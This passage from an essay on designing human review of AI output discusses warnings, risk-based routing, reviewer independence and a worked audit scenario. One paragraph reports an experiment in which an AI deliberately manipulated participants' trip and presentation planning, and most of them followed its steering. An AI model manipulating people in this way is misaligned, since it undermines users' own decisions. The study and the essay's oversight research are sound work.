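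Hiding part of the AI's explanation is a subtler way to make people think. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this on people finding the shortest route through a network or correcting spelling and grammar. Those who saw a partial explanation followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw none, but a full explanation worked better still. Extra effort doesn't help much if reviewers spend it reconstructing what the software could have shown them.

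A well-timed warning may work as well as requiring effort from reviewers. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with an AI that tried to manipulate them. Participants without help followed its steering 71.7% of the time. This fell to 53.7% when a second program warned people as the manipulation happened, and requiring a written response to the warning had no detectable added benefit. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Warnings also depend on software that recognizes the problem, and reviewers would probably ignore them if they appeared on every output.

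Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting and report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that general warnings also help. Stressing the risk that the AI is wrong seems to work better than quoting its accuracy, even though "wrong 10% of the time" and "right 90% of the time" mean the same thing.

The software company Atlassian tested an "Early Draft" label by asking 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal with two basic flaws. Those who read an AI-polished version were 22% less likely to flag one flaw and 15% less likely to flag the other than those who read the rough version, although they spent 62% more time on it. A third group read the polished version with the label and a request for feedback, and was as willing to criticize as the group that read the rough version.

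Atlassian says that this almost entirely cancels the effect of the polish. But the published summary includes no figures for the flaws the third group found, and willingness to criticize is weak evidence of scrutiny. Participants also received the label and the request together, so either could have made the difference. A label is easy to add, but it would probably lose its effect if an employer put it on everything, including finished work.

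### Flagging an error without having to fix it

On many review screens, approving an output takes one click, while objecting requires a reason or a correction. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of this extra work with 2,784 online workers, who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures but told the workers that an AI had produced them. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

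Those workers flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared after statistical adjustment). In effect, the extra work raised their threshold for objecting. Letting reviewers flag an error and leaving the correction to someone else should therefore catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, which is preferable when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. One of the workshop groups also proposed separating the two jobs, mainly so that reviewers wouldn't slip back into grading.

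Employers still need reviewers' reasons to tell a real check from an empty one. They can avoid favoring either verdict by asking for about the same effort whether the output passes or fails, such as one line on what the reviewer checked. This is an inference from the experiment, which didn't test such a rule.

### Showing reviewers what their work does

Reviewers who never learn what happened to their corrections lack evidence that would make them feel competent. Faas and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers how many errors they have found, or how many students passed because of their review. The best evidence from reviewers at work is still the statistics tutors' higher mastery ratings after their software changed, but those ratings don't show whether the tutors caught more errors.

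Somebody has to trace what each correction led to, and the results may discourage the reviewer. Reviewers can learn from a list of their mistaken objections, but it is unpleasant to read. Faas and colleagues add that a count of unchecked outputs could overwhelm reviewers or lead them to think they should check everything. A model learns from so many ratings that no one can say what a single rater's work changed, so an employer could honestly show raters only the effect of the whole group's ratings.

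Another approach is to strengthen reviewers' sense of purpose through contact with the people their work affects. The best-known evidence is a field experiment in *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007), in which fundraising callers had a brief, respectful meeting with someone who benefited from their work. Afterwards they spent 142% more time on the phone and raised 171% more money, while the control groups didn't improve significantly.

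Grant and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments with an editing task, which is closer to checking than fundraising is. In one, respectful contact with beneficiaries made people persist longer because they felt their work had an effect. In the other, the effect of contact on persistence depended on how significant the task was. Employers also need accuracy, and someone can edit for an hour without noticing a subtle mistake. Earlier research on such contact focused on students, call-centre workers and volunteers, as *A field experiment on the impact of beneficiary contact* (2021) points out, so salaried experts may react differently.

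A short meeting with a beneficiary takes little effort, but it can fail if the beneficiary is hostile, or if the reviewer cares more but still can't change the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn that a stronger bond with the people affected could add to reviewers' sense of overload. One workshop participant already felt bad about lowering students' marks, and a reviewer who has met the students might start to overlook errors that favour them.

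Telling reviewers that their comments matter is dishonest when a review changes nothing, though it might work until they found out. It would be better to give someone the job of acting on the comments. Some reviews are useful even if they lead to no corrections. An audit that finds no errors in 500 outputs still helps a hospital judge how far it can rely on the system. Reviewers can accept that as a reason for dull work, and in Deci's 1994 experiment it helped to admit that the task might be dull. If nobody would act on the result whatever it was, it would be more honest to stop the review.

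### Choice, variety and a share of the making

Giving reviewers free choice supports their autonomy but can leave the worst outputs unread. The workshop participants noticed this tension. They valued control over their time but gave some of it up in their designs because they thought a clear role mattered more.

An employer can resolve most of this by deciding which outputs need a check and letting reviewers decide how to check them. Reviewers could choose the order, the tests and when to take a break, and perhaps spend an hour a week on whatever looks suspicious to them. This costs the employer little, but it fails when reviewers have no real choice, for example when they may pick any order but have only 15 seconds for each output.

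Reviewers can maintain their interest and skill by also doing some of the work themselves. A radiologist, for example, would write some reports from scratch, and a developer would write some of the code. The evidence for this is indirect. In Lee's experiment, people who drafted a text before using AI kept their sense of meaning, and in Ehsan's hospital study, a clinician chose to make one plan a week without AI. Faas and colleagues also suggest combining oversight with other tasks when the oversight is dull.

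Making something takes much longer than checking it, which is why the employer bought the AI. Switching from working with AI to working alone can also be unpleasant, and Wu's participants lost interest when they did it. People who enjoy making things may also redo the AI's work instead of looking for its errors, as most of the workshop participants did at first.

### Short sessions and rotation

Breaks help when attention tires, but they won't restore interest that has faded over months. Mackworth's watchers recovered after half an hour's rest, but the English mammogram readers, who chose their own breaks, found as many cancers late in a long batch as early on. Fixed short sessions therefore make most sense for people who watch an agent live and can't pause it. For a queue of texts or images, letting reviewers stop when they want seems about as safe and gives them more freedom.

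Rotating reviewers between queues should reduce monotony, and a newcomer may question errors that the regular reviewer has stopped noticing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, along with training to recognize fatigue, to protect the attention of people who oversee agents. But a reviewer who changes subject every week may never learn where the AI tends to go wrong in each one, and the benefit would wear off quickly if the queues were equally dull. No experiment seems to have tested rotation among people who review AI output, so both the benefit and the drawback are inferences.

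### Fewer outputs, chosen for risk

Software can score each output for risk and route only the riskiest to people. Reviewers then have fewer outputs to check, so they can look more carefully, and those outputs are likelier to contain errors, so they have more reason to. In the simple model of a reviewer's choice, someone with no interest in checking stopped when the error rate fell below 7.1%. A queue with errors in 10% of outputs would therefore keep that person checking without a bonus or an appeal to purpose. The higher error rate should also weaken the low-prevalence effect.

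One workshop participant wanted to start with the grades the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". That is a good place to start, but reviewing only those grades would miss cases where the AI is confident and wrong. Software that selects outputs for review will also miss these errors if it shares the AI's blind spots. The only protection is to check a random sample of the outputs it didn't select, which is dull because few contain errors. Reviewers may also treat the fact that an output was flagged as risky as evidence against it, and raise more false alarms.

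### Colleagues and independence

Discussion gives reviewers company and helps them agree on what counts as an error. Tutors enjoyed sharing chats, and clinicians said they followed the AI less blindly after seeing colleagues overrule it. Neither study measured whether discussion helped reviewers catch more errors. They could catch fewer if the most confident person speaks first, so reviewers should record their own judgments before they talk. A "Board of Shame" would also draw attention to the funniest mistakes, which may not be the most harmful.

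Reviewers also need to be free to object. A developer who wants to ship a feature today gains by approving the AI's code, and so does a manager whose bonus depends on output. In the model of a reviewer's choice, finding an error was worth 20. If the same person loses 15 from a delay, finding the error is worth only 5, and without any interest in checking they stop when the error rate falls below about 29%. If someone who loses nothing from a delay does the review instead, that threshold returns to 7.1%.

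No experiment covered here compares independent reviewers of AI output with reviewers who benefit from approval, so this argument rests on the model and on related work such as Zhou's study of auditors, who leaned towards what their firm seemed to want. Separation also has drawbacks. An outsider knows less about the job and takes longer. A reviewer who loses nothing by a delay may object too readily. Two people who share a boss and a deadline aren't independent in practice, even if their roles are separate.

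### A week with 2,000 answers

Suppose four auditors each have 25 hours a week to check a total of 2,000 AI answers to customers' questions. That gives them three minutes per answer, which is enough for a skim. Sixty of the answers contain errors, and the auditors catch 24 of those, or 40%. Most of these numbers are invented, but a few follow the studies.

In the new week, software runs fixed checks, such as whether each cited source exists, then ranks the answers by risk. The riskiest 400 of the 2,000 answers contain 42 of the 60 errors. A proper check takes eight minutes per answer, but ten for the riskiest 400, because the auditor first reads the question and sources and writes down the expected conclusion.

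| Step | Hours for the team | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Check the 400 riskiest answers, judging first | 66.7 | Evidence for judging first, though mixed; inference for the routing |
| Check a random 100 of the other 1,600 | 13.3 | Statistical reasoning |
| Check 15 answers with seeded errors | 2.5 | Evidence from other search tasks |
| Answer some questions without AI | 8 | Inference from writing experiments |
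| Discuss disagreements, after recording judgments | 4 | Inference from field studies |
| Meet customers for half an hour | 2 | Evidence on persistence, not on errors caught |
| Trace what last week's corrections changed | 3.5 | Weak evidence from the tutors |

Three further changes take no time away from review. The auditors choose their own breaks, swap subjects every month, and report to someone whom the company doesn't judge by how many answers go out. It is an inference that any of these would help, although the evidence on mammogram readers gives some support for letting auditors choose their breaks.

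If a proper check catches 80% of the errors in the answers the auditors read, they find about 34 among the risky answers and one in the sample, roughly ten more than before. But nobody reads the answers containing about 17 of the errors in the low-risk pile, where skimming used to catch seven. If those are the errors that could hurt someone, the new week is worse, so the ranking has to account for harm as well as likelihood.

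The gain depends heavily on two assumptions. The software must put at least 47% of the errors into the riskiest fifth of the answers, or reviewers would find more by skimming everything. If proper checks catch only 60% of errors, reviewers find about 26 in the new week, hardly more than in the old one. They would find no errors in the random sample in about 40% of weeks, so the team should pool several weeks of results before it concludes that the low-risk pile is safe.

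It would be wise to change one thing at a time, so that the team can tell which change helped. Even then, with 15 seeded errors a week split between two halves of the team, it would take about 11 weeks to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 80%.

### Should machines do the dull checking?

Redesigning review tasks may seem misplaced, since dull checking could go to software, which doesn't get bored, and people could check only what software can't. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test, while people refused 14%. No redesign described here has come close to making up that difference.

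The objection is right for checks that follow a fixed rule. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for social science research in which code does the checks that have a definite answer, and people make the judgments at set points, before they can see the results that depend on them. The paper argues that such a workflow can substantially reduce failures, though it includes no observations of how carefully people worked at those points.

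The errors that programs leave for people may be the ones people miss most, however. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, which a program could often find by comparing the figure with the table. They caught 31% of the errors that could be recognized only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Catching such errors calls for training and expertise more than motivation.

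Software can also make the remaining work duller. If it removed 89% of the 60 errors in the auditors' week, about seven would remain among more than 1,900 answers, or roughly one in 300. Even the interested reviewer in the earlier model stops checking well before errors become that rare. Software that ranks answers for people to check avoids this problem better than software that removes errors and leaves people to read the rest.

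No one knows in advance exactly what the software can't check, so people find out by looking at outputs it has passed, most of which are fine. A random sample reduces this dull work, perhaps to 100 answers a week instead of 2,000, but someone still has to read them carefully. Because the sample is small and its purpose is easy to explain, it may be more reasonable to rely on reviewers' internalized motivation here than with a queue of thousands.
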